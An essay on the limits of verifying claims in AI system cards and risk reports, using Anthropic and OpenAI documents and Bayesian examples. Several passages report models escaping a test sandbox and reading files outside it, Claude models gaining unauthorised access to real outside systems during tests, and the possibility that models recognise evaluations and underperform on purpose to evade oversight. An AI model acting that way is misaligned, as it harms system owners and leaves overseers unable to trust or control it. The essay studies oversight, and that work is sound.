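# Limits on what outside readers can verify from AI system cards

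## What system cards claim and what verifying a claim means

A system card is a document in which an AI developer reports how it tested a new model, which risks it found and what protections it added. Developers usually publish the card on the day of release. For most people outside the company, it is the fullest account they will get of what the developer believed about the model when it judged the release acceptable.

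The system card grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* at the 2019 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. They described a short document that would accompany a trained model and report the model's intended uses and its measured performance across different groups of people and conditions. The older name is still sometimes used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 opens with a list of corrections, one of which changes "model card" to "system card" on page 13.

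Cards have become much longer since 2019, but their length varies by developer. In the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's 150-page card with Google's brief one for Gemini 3 Pro, and in *GPT 5.5* he found OpenAI's card much thinner than Anthropic's. A longer card gives critics more claims to dispute, so the number of faults they find is a poor guide to which company is more careful.

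### The Claude Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, is a good example of a current system card. Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco, and Claude is its family of large language models. Most of the card consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They cover help with chemical and biological weapons, AI research, cyberattacks, answers to harmful requests, and behaviour as an agent, when the model carries out long tasks with software tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding model, Claude Opus 5, is a little over 190 pages long. About forty pages deal with alignment (roughly, whether the model acts as its makers intend), about as many with ordinary abilities such as coding and mathematics, and nearly thirty with "model welfare", which includes how the model describes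 its own circumstances and what it prefers.

These documents use the word "model" for several different things. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, and the developer saves copies of them along the way. These copies are called checkpoints, though Anthropic calls them snapshots. Anthropic also makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which are the filters, monitoring and other measures that limit harmful use. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic states that its results come from the final snapshot with safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. For the Opus 5.5 card, however, the company tested the model as a coding agent without the extra safeguards that customers' requests pass through, and it used a helpful-only variant to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. Anyone who repeats either test on the commercial product is therefore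 testing a different system from the one Anthropic tested.

Anthropic compares some results with thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new kind. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Another threshold concerns how much AI speeds up the company's own research.

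A risk report is published periodically and separately from system cards. It covers all of a developer's models and argues how large the remaining risk is, given both capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its case on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) as eight numbered claims, two of them with sub-claims. It expresses likelihoods in words, calling strong covert capabilities "unlikely" and unknown severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". Anthropic lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, could be more common than the company believes.

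A card then mostly records what the new model changes in that larger argument, so its headline judgement can change for reasons that have little to do with the model. In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Opus 5 as very low. On 1 September, it raised the rating to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a single model offered with two levels of safeguards). It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, the Opus 5.5 card kept the rating at low and cited the August report for the reasons.

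### Who reads a card, and with what access

Most critics have only the card's text. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, published in November, Mowshowitz (2026), probably the most persistent of these critics, reviewed the card for Anthropic's next model. He agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 and tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was low, but he disputed the decision that the model had not crossed the threshold for speeding up AI research. He based part of his case on a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3.

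Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, worked from even less, using only the web page on which Anthropic launched Opus 5.5. A table on the page compares the model's scores with those of Opus 5. On one science benchmark, the score rises from 29.0 percent for Opus 5 to 58.7 percent for Opus 5.5. Maier noticed that the page gives an effort setting (how long the model may think) for the tests but does not specify which setting produced the Opus 5 scores. A lower setting for Opus 5 would inflate the gap. He wrote that he had no evidence for an accusation, only "an absence".

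Other critics test the public model as well as reading the text. Anyone with an account can send Opus 5.5 inputs and see its outputs, which is called black-box access. The testing firm Artificial Analysis does this on a large scale. For its page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, it ran ten benchmarks at the highest effort setting. The model produced 260 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the run cost $8,708.20. The firm reported these figures itself, and another tester with the money could repeat the run. White-box access means being able to inspect the weights and the model's internal activity. Some developers publish their weights, which gives this access to anyone with enough hardware. Anthropic does not publish the weights of Opus 5.5 and decides who outside the company may inspect them.

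The remaining critics have access that the public lacks, though the amount varies widely. As part of its assessment before release, METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks. Under an unpaid agreement, it had ten business days of access through an API, the channel by which programs send a model requests. METR drafted the summary for the card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. A month later, three METR researchers published a review of the August risk report's argument about misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the confidential internal version of the report. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access resembling an employee's, would see more than METR did in either case.

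### Verifying, corroborating and trusting

People use the word "verified" loosely. Testing a model is weaker than verifying what its developer wrote about it, but a reader who learns that outside experts tested a model may assume they verified the developer's claims.

Verifying a claim means examining evidence that would very probably have been different if the claim were false. Corroborating a claim means finding independent evidence that agrees with it, though that evidence might well have turned up even if the claim were false. A reader who finds a claim plausible has no new evidence and judges only that it fits with what they already know. A reader who trusts the source accepts the claim because of who made it, perhaps because the developer has been right before or would face serious consequences for lying.

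Verification and corroboration differ in degree, and Bayes' rule gives the scale. For a claim C and a piece of evidence E:

odds of C after seeing E = odds of C before × P(E if C is true) ÷ P(E if C is false)

How strongly a favourable test result supports a claim depends on how likely that result would be if the claim were false. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that an outside test would support it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false. A favourable result multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the reader's confidence from 50 to 60 percent. If the test would support a false claim only 1 percent of the time, the same result raises the reader's confidence to about 99 percent. A developer that chooses what a tester sees can make a favourable result more likely even when the claim is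 false.

In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic concludes that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers and adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR, an external tester, asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. But METR stated that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold", and it did not try to assess the model's alignment. Its work therefore corroborates Anthropic's account on one subject, the acceleration of AI research. Both organisations worded this accurately, but a hurried reader could still think that METR had checked Anthropic's conclusion.

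Readers can also verify where a system card came from without verifying its claims. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) describes a system card as a machine-readable file that software generates automatically, checks against a fixed template and signs. A valid signature would be excellent evidence that the developer issued this exact file and that nobody altered it later, but it would not make the test results inside any more believable.

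In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to think someone else has it. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced it alone. It is therefore not strange for an outsider to rely on a developer's account of its own tests, but the outsider needs grounds for doing so. A physicist's co-authors can usually ask to see the data, and their careers don't depend on whether one product is released on time.

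### Six kinds of claim

How much a reader can verify, rather than take on trust, depends on the type of claim. The table gives one example of each type. Five come from the Opus 5.5 card, and the example of a single observed behaviour comes from the Mythos 5.1 card.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single observed behaviour | In the Mythos 5.1 card: a testing partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and read files outside it | The transcript and system logs of that run | Logs showing that the model never left the sandbox | The partner, and Anthropic as far as the partner shared its records |
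| Measured rate | The model gave harmless answers to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5 | A rerun on both models with the same requests, grading and settings, showing the same gap | A careful rerun showing no gap, or the opposite one | Anthropic holds the original requests and grades; the public can try its own |
| Negative finding | "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" | Full records of the search, with every reported jailbreak and its rating | A record of such a jailbreak from before publication | Anthropic and the testers it engaged |
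| Statement about process | Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production | Configuration files and logs of the test runs | Logs showing those safeguards switched on | Anthropic |
| Comparison with a threshold | Internal measures do not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI | The measurements, plus a fixed rule for "sustained" and "attributable" | The same measurements showing a doubling under that rule | Anthropic |
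| Overall judgement of risk | The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | No single record; each step of the argument would have to survive checking | A broken step that the argument cannot do without | Scattered, and some of it does not exist yet |

A claim about a single observed behaviour is the easiest to verify, because one authentic log is enough. In the sandbox case, an outside party made the observation, so the developer could not easily have hidden it. Anthropic also rates the incident as low in severity, but no log can confirm that rating because it is a judgement about the event. Advertising also mixes events with judgements. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), a tester used the model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in under a day, a job that the company estimates would take a team of engineers weeks. A log could confirm the migration, but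 not the estimate, because nobody observed a team doing the same job.

Readers need to know how many trials a success rate is based on to judge its precision. On the launch page, Anthropic reports that when it asked the model to cut the loading times of a web app, the model succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts. If the attempts were independent and alike, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 87 to 99.9 percent. Larger samples give narrower intervals. Anthropic's broadest alignment test, the automated behavioural audit, puts the model through roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). Readers cannot judge from that number whether the scenarios resemble real use or whether the grading was right.

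Negative findings, such as those about jailbreaks (techniques that get a model past its safeguards), can be read in two ways. Taken literally, "We have not found evidence" of a critical jailbreak describes Anthropic's search up to the day of publication, and it remains true even if a stranger discovers one the following week. But readers want to know whether such a jailbreak exists. The stranger's discovery would settle that question, but no amount of unsuccessful searching could. At best, it can set an upper limit on how common something is. Ruling out, at 95 percent confidence, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 uses without a sighting, assuming that the uses are typical and the monitor never misses.

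Monitors miss things, and so do the people who choose what to monitor. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example. In July, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, the company noticed that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found nothing else as severe. The July count was honest but too low because of where the company had looked. Anthropic noticed the gap while preparing to give outsiders access, which is a point in favour of such access.

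Statements about process matter because a test score means little if the developer trained the model on the test. They are also the claims that readers are least able to check from the text. In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark. Anthropic later corrected the card to say that it had trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets, although the reported scores came from a semi-private set that it had not used in training. Without the correction, the card would have given readers no reason to suspect an error.

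Comparing a model with a threshold requires both a measurement and a definition of the threshold, and the definition is often the vaguer of the two. Whether research at Anthropic has doubled in pace depends on how long a "sustained" increase must last and on how one separates AI's contribution from that of new staff or more computing power. On biology, Mowshowitz complained that he could not tell what higher number would have triggered CB-2. He still found the verdict plausible because the improvement over the previous model seemed too small to matter. Sometimes a developer chooses protections without determining whether a model passes the threshold. Anthropic concedes in the Opus 5 card that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and says it applies the matching protections as a precaution, which leaves no finding for a critic to overturn.

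An overall judgement of risk has all the weaknesses of the claims it rests on, and it also depends on how those claims are weighed. A claim that risk is "low" is also nearly impossible for events to refute, because we would expect a year without catastrophe whether the risk was low or uncomfortably high.

### What "conclusive" means

Whether evidence is conclusive depends on the claim being tested, the standard of proof, and how honest the reader assumes the developer to be. The logs that would settle what happened in the sandbox incident would barely change an estimate of the overall risk. Courts decide most civil cases on what is more likely than not but require much stronger proof for a criminal conviction. Similarly, a firm choosing a coding assistant can reasonably accept weaker evidence than a government deciding whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

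Hardwig observed in "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991) that people who rely on an expert need that expert to be truthful, competent, conscientious and aware of the limits of their own knowledge. The missed transcripts and the misdescribed training data were lapses in care or self-knowledge, and Anthropic disclosed both. A reader who assumes that developers are truthful but fallible will want someone to recheck their work. If a developer might mislead, rechecking the records it provides is not enough, because it could have selected or altered them.

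Conclusive evidence, in the strict sense, is strong enough to settle a stated claim to a stated standard even if the developer wished to mislead. This is stricter than anything we ask of scientists, and nothing in these examples suggests an intent to deceive. But outside scrutiny is useful because the developer may not be truthful and careful. If we assumed it was, the card would already settle every statement about process, and outsiders would have almost nothing left to check. Calling the evidence for a claim inconclusive in this sense does not accuse the developer of deception. It can still be sensible to act on a claim that a reliable source has made and an outsider has corroborated.

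Publishing more does not necessarily bring readers closer to that standard. In "Transparency and the Ethics of Communication" (2006), the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished disclosure, which puts information within reach, from communication that its audience can follow and assess. By her test, a score without its effort setting, or a threshold without the number that would trigger it, is disclosed but hardly assessable. Adding a sentence that gives the setting would help readers assess the score, whereas another fifty pages of scores would not.

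The standard applies to critics and auditors as well. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, that it redacted nothing, and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. The earlier drafts and the correspondence, which METR and Anthropic hold, would confirm or refute this account of the process.

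## What close reading of the text can establish

Someone who has only the published text can check whether its numbers are possible, whether the summary matches the detail, and whether the document agrees with earlier cards and with the company's safety policy. They can also check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, and whether something else would explain the results equally well. These checks need no cooperation from the developer, and outside readers have used them to find errors.

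### Numbers and labels

If 16 people answer a yes-or-no question, the share who say yes has to be a multiple of 6.25 percent, so a card that reported 72 percent would contain a mistake. The same reasoning sometimes recovers a detail the developer left out. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard software problems. If every run covered all 45 problems and marked each as solved or unsolved, an average that rounds to 21.24 requires at least 17 runs. The score therefore doesn't come from one lucky attempt, though readers can't tell from the arithmetic whether the grading was right.

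Small sample sizes are easy to overlook. In the same report, Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 technical staff it surveyed believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Even if the 16 were a random sample, that result would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with up to 17 percent of the staff believing it. For the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people, one of whom thought the company already had such a replacement, according to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. The two results are too close to show that opinion inside the company had changed.

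Readers also catch mislabelled charts. In *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest*, a reader of the Mythos Preview card pointed out a chart captioned "Dishonesty rate" on which the new model scored highest, at 80.0 percent. The chart's title and the surrounding text suggested that it showed honesty instead. A chart of hallucinations (content the model makes up) had the same problem. When the reader then gave the file to Opus 4.6 and asked it to find issues in the plots, it flagged both charts.

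The contradiction shows that the caption or the title is wrong, but not which one. The notes in *Honesty & Hallucinations* treat the 80.0 percent as an honesty rate, up from 76.0 percent for Opus 4.6, which is almost certainly correct. Someone would have to check the data or code behind the chart to confirm this, which the reader asked Anthropic to do. Anthropic issued a first list of corrections on 8 April, the day after it published the card, and neither chart is on it.

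### Earlier documents and safety policies

Close reading can also reveal small discrepancies within a long document. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 is limited enough to consider the risk from automated research "low for the time being". Two pages later, it cites the same limits to conclude that the risk is "very low". The two statements are compatible, but the second needs a stronger argument, and Anthropic doesn't give one between the two passages.

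Comparing a card with earlier ones can show that a developer has changed the wording of a promise. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic made a commitment covering "all future frontier models" above a certain level of capability. In the Opus 4.6 card, it restated the commitment as covering "all future models" above that level. Anthropic restored the original wording on 10 February 2026 without saying who had noticed the difference, but anyone with both cards could have found it. Scores are harder to compare across cards because developers change their tests. For example, the honesty test in the Mythos Preview card was a new and harder version, so its results can't be compared with those in earlier cards.

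The best-known dispute of this kind concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls for special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research if it poses a high cybersecurity risk. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI placed in that category. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the policy with what OpenAI had published about the release and concluded that the company had not put those safeguards in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the accusation and the company's reply. The accusation had legal weight because SB 53, a California law, has since January required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

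OpenAI did not dispute that it had left the safeguards out. It said they are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacks this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the new model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

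Reading the two documents side by side shows that OpenAI relied on a condition that at least some careful readers could not find in the framework. It also shows that OpenAI explained the rule in the same document that applied it, so nobody could hold the release to an interpretation fixed beforehand. The comparison can't show whether the model has long-range autonomy. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks", which sounds like autonomy, but also says that a user can steer the model while it works. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for autonomy and relies on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently, which is a reason to doubt OpenAI's finding but doesn't refute it.

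In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the company's August report, Mowshowitz expects developers in general to change a threshold, or find another way around it, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to act with caution when a model is obviously risky but hasn't technically crossed the threshold. He thinks a company may sometimes relax its rules, but he wants much stronger reasons for doing so when a release is pending.

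### Premises and other explanations

A reader of a risk report can check whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. The February report's section on automated research contains a table of evidence that Opus 4.6 can't yet do the work of an entry-level researcher. On one internal set of research tasks, the model reached or nearly reached the highest score on most tasks. On another, Anthropic would have taken a score below 0.6 to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. Neither result supports the conclusion any longer, and Anthropic acknowledges that the conclusion is getting harder to demonstrate with tests. It therefore rests mostly on the survey of 16 staff.

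Anthropic also argues for less than it needs to show. It argues that the model can't *fully automate* research, but at the end of the section it judges that its models don't reach a threshold that also covers models able to "otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. A model could do that without replacing anyone. The median survey respondent estimated that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. Anthropic does address acceleration in one row of the table, where it estimates that progress has been fairly steady, but it says it has low confidence in the estimate.

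Sometimes the premises are sound but a second explanation fits the results equally well. Anthropic's August argument about misalignment depends heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. Part of the evidence is that the models do badly on tests of hidden reasoning. Mowshowitz objected that a model with such capabilities might also recognise the tests and underperform on purpose, so a bad score is weaker evidence than it appears. He granted that other evidence was somewhat reassuring.

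He had a different objection to Anthropic's claim that it would be somewhat likely to contain the harm from severe misalignment it did not know about. He argued that if the company hasn't detected a problem, it probably hasn't contained it either. Anthropic also argued that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models. He replied that the company had missed its models' break-ins to real websites during tests until it reviewed old records. He did not accept Anthropic's list of eight routes to catastrophe as grounds for ruling out any others, because the company had already thought about how to handle those eight.

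Still, he accepted several of the claims he criticised, without contradicting himself. He thinks the models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now, "despite my skepticism of the value of the particular evidence presented".

### Why the text can't confirm a test

A reader can show from the text alone that an argument is invalid by describing how its premises could be true and its conclusion false or, for an argument about probabilities, how the premises could be true and the conclusion still unlikely. But whether the premises are true depends on what happened inside the company. A sentence reporting a test would read the same if staff had run the test as described, accidentally run a different one, or not run it at all. If the developer is mistaken or wants to mislead, the sentence is about as likely to appear when the claim is false as when it is true, so by Bayes' rule it barely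 changes the odds that the claim is true.

Developers' corrections show some of what close reading misses. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview described red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a protection) of the system that monitors the company's models. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that the red-teaming had covered only one key component of that system, which readers could not have learned by rereading the text. In the Mythos Preview card itself, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to the new model but that came from Opus 4.6. Only someone with the transcripts could have caught that error. In the same round of corrections, Anthropic changed its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare, to match the latest version of that group's report. Eleos could have caught that error itself because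 it had its own records to compare.

When Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, one of the errors it fixed was a sentence that misdescribed the results in a figure. Any reader could have found this error by comparing the sentence with the figure.

A card that passes many checks deserves somewhat more confidence, since careless work tends to leave contradictions. But a developer that intends to mislead can easily write a card that is consistent and complete. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes an automated system in which several language models read a developer's public documents and score how fully those documents cover a framework of 23 topics, with the most weight on safety. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. The leading developers covered about 80 percent of the framework, most others less than 60 percent, and the largest gaps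 included tests for deceptive behaviour. Scores like these help readers find what a developer has left out, but a well-written account of a test that never took place would score as high as an honest one.

*Blueprints of Trust* identifies two omissions that further limit what readers can verify. Developers disclose little about where their training data came from or how they cleaned it, so outsiders can't check claims that depend on the data. Most cards also focus on the model and omit details of the surrounding system, such as who can log in, which software is out of date and what the company records. Readers can therefore check whether a card's description of the model is coherent but still know very little about the product in use.

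### METR's review of the automated-research argument

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assesses the February argument about automated research. Besides the public text, METR had a confidential supplement and answers from Anthropic's staff, and it tried to mark where its conclusions depended on this additional material. The review therefore shows fairly well where the public text alone is not enough.

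Much of METR's criticism concerned the survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". This covered every estimate from zero to just under 50 percent, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. The survey also opened by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the label on the table containing the key question described capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing might nudge people towards reassuring answers. Its own experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity also led it to doubt that people judge such effects accurately.

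Five of the 16 respondents did not at first choose the "unlikely" answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not contact the other 11 in the same way, so any misreadings among them stayed in the count, and the procedure could only move the result toward "unlikely". METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations, but not the conversations themselves, and found no sign of strong pressure.

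In private correspondence, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR wrote in its public summary that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic could have accurately written that 15 participants put the chance below 50 percent, some after a follow-up, and that one gave no direct answer. METR rated this a significant issue, its term for a problem that adds real uncertainty without overturning the conclusion. It released a second version of the review without this criticism because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

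METR concluded that the evidence in the Risk Report was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on that evidence alone. Yet it agreed that the risk was very low. It had tested the model itself, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's private answers were also evidence of lower risk, although METR didn't consider them sufficient on their own.

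A bad argument for a claim is not evidence against the claim, so this is not a contradiction. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 4 to 1 (80 percent) that a model can't automate research and takes a staff survey to be strong evidence that multiplies the odds by 5. The odds are now 20 to 1, or about 95 percent. If the reader then learns that the survey is poor and should have multiplied the odds by only 1.25, the odds fall to 5 to 1, or about 83 percent. The reader is less confident than before learning this, but still slightly more confident than at the start. If months of uneventful public use then multiply the odds by 10, they reach 50 to 1, or 98 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but METR's reasoning follows the same pattern.

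A weak argument counts against its conclusion when the author would surely have used a better one if it existed. A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, so a reader may reasonably wonder why it based a judgement about catastrophe on 16 people. But METR found that Anthropic had left useful further evidence out of the public report, which weakens the inference that it had no better argument.

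A reader of the public text could have found most of what was wrong with the survey, but could not have confirmed the miscount. The Opus 4.6 card gave the five initial answers and the follow-up, while the Risk Report gave only the final count of none. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh noticed the problem in the card. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes him calling the case "flimsy", noting that the signal initially came from only 11 of 16 people, and warning of groupthink and social pressure. A very alert reader might also have seen that Anthropic never quite said that all five had changed their answers, but would have needed Anthropic's records to find out whether they had. METR's original review raised a smaller point that nobody could have found without the questionnaire. The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the software, and Anthropic omitted that word from the Risk Report,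 which made the staff's scepticism sound slightly broader than it was.

### Whether cards will get worse

One reason to put more outside effort into reading cards is the forecast that their quality will decline. Developers may leave more of the writing to AI once it is convenient but before it is reliable. As releases speed up, they may test earlier checkpoints instead of the version they release. They will have more trade secrets to protect, so more of the argument will rest on evidence that readers can't see. The greatest concern is the incentive to mislead. If the risks grow and governments become willing to halt a project, a developer that honestly reports high risk will have far more to lose than it does today.

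On this view, critical reviews would push developers to spend more on their cards and would stop other people from relying on bad ones. They could also help the developer's own staff. If a company ever releases a dangerous model, most of its employees may sincerely believe it is safe because nobody has shown them how thin the evidence is. Besides looking for mistakes themselves, reviewers can send a test's results to the people who designed it and ask how they interpret them.

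The forecast could be wrong. AI also makes it easier to repeat experiments and read every transcript, and developers may take more care as more people depend on the results. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic has corrected several documents within days, and Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of its periodic risk reports, now thinks they reveal a lot the company did not have to disclose. But developers have so far risked fairly little by being candid, so this record is weak evidence of how they would behave if candour could stop a release.

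Scrutiny can also backfire, because a company that gets only criticism for publishing a long card has a reason to publish less, as do its rivals. The reader who found the mislabelled charts thanked Anthropic for the detail and urged it not to reduce errors by publishing less. Proponents of close scrutiny suggest that critics also press less open companies. For example, when a developer admits to a mistake in training, a critic can dispute its claim that the mistake was harmless and, in the same review, ask its competitors whether they made it too. The competitors can still decline to answer, so this only works if customers, journalists or governments hold the refusal against them.

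## Evidence the developer selects or withholds

Readers of a system card see only what the developer chose to publish. A developer can mislead them without saying anything false by publishing its good results and withholding the bad ones, and checking the card for internal consistency will not reveal this.

### Selection, omission and redaction

A falsehood is an untrue statement, whether its author lied or made a mistake. Anthropic published one, apparently by accident, when it misdescribed the training data for Opus 4.5. Selection means choosing which of several comparable results to publish based on how they turned out. Omission means leaving out a fact that would change how readers judge the rest. Redaction means removing material from a document before publication. If a developer redacts openly, it marks the gap or mentions it in a note.

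An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because it leaves no sentence to compare with the records. Maier noticed that the Opus 5.5 launch page gave no effort setting because tables of scores normally include one, but readers won't notice that a test is missing if they never expected it. When a redaction is disclosed, readers at least know where to ask. METR (2026), in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, disclosed that it had read five passages missing from the public version, so outsiders knew how many passages they lacked and that someone outside the company had seen them.

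A developer can select evidence without intending to mislead. A team that gets a surprisingly bad score will look for a bug in the grading and rerun the test if it finds one, but it usually won't look after a pleasing score. Even if every rerun is justified, the published scores will be too favourable on average. Leaving evidence out can also hurt the developer's own case, as METR found when Anthropic omitted useful evidence from its February report.

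### Reasons for withholding

Developers withhold some material because it is dangerous to publish. If a card included the prompts that got a model to explain a step in making a pathogen, anyone could copy them. Other material is private. The transcripts that would confirm many claims contain customers' conversations, and colleagues may recognise who wrote a quoted answer in a survey of 16 staff. Developers also withhold trade secrets, such as training methods. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting most of the evidence that METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

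The trade-secret reason is the hardest for outsiders to judge. A company that worries about a race between AI developers has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to keep its methods from rivals, and either leads to the same redaction.

Withholding misleads readers most when the reason for it applies more often to bad results than to good ones. Privacy usually applies to both. If a developer withholds every transcript that contains a customer's name, readers have fewer transcripts, but the remaining ones may still be fairly representative. Concern about misuse applies more to bad results, because the transcripts that are most dangerous to publish are those in which the model succeeded at something harmful. Trade secrets cause a similar problem for evidence about how much AI speeds up research, since rivals would most like to see the methods that sped it up the most. A developer can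 therefore redact honestly and still leave readers with evidence that makes its models look safer or less capable than they are.

Developers can reduce this problem by publishing a test's results without its sensitive details. A developer could report how many of 40 trials the model completed on a task related to biological weapons, without describing the task. This works less well for trade secrets, because the result itself may be valuable to a rival.

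### Five published passes

A simple example shows how much selection can matter. Suppose a safe model passes each test with probability 0.9, an unsafe model passes each with probability 0.5, and test results are independent. The developer publishes five passes.

If the developer ran only five tests, a safe model would produce this result with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and an unsafe model with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. The evidence favours safety by about 19 to 1. A reader who started at even odds should be about 95 percent confident that the model is safe.

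Now suppose that the developer ran ten tests, and the reader learns only that the model passed at least five of them. For a model that passes each test with probability p, the probability of this is:

P(at least 5 of 10) = sum from k = 5 to 10 of C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of ten. The formula gives a probability of more than 0.999 for the safe model and about 0.62 for the unsafe one, so the evidence favours safety by only about 1.6 to 1. If the developer had run 20 tests, an unsafe model would have had a more than 99 percent chance of passing at least five, so the five passes would be almost no evidence of safety.

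| What the reader knows | Probability if the model is safe | Probability if it is unsafe | What the evidence favours | Confidence in safety, starting from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer ran five tests and the model passed all five | 0.59 | 0.031 | Safety, 19 to 1 | 95 percent |
| The developer ran either five or ten tests, with equal probability, and published five passes | 0.80 | 0.33 | Safety, 2.4 to 1 | 71 percent |
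| The developer ran ten tests and the model passed at least five | Over 0.999 | 0.62 | Safety, 1.6 to 1 | 62 percent |
| The developer ran ten tests and the model passed exactly five | 0.0015 | 0.25 | Danger, 165 to 1 | 0.6 percent |

The second row is probably closest to the position of someone reading a real card. This reader has no evidence that the developer hid anything, and thinks it equally likely that the developer ran only five tests or ran ten and reported five passes. Theuncertainty reduces the odds that the model is safe from 19 to 1 to 2.4 to 1, because an unsafe model is about 20 times as likely to produce at least five passes in ten tests as in five.

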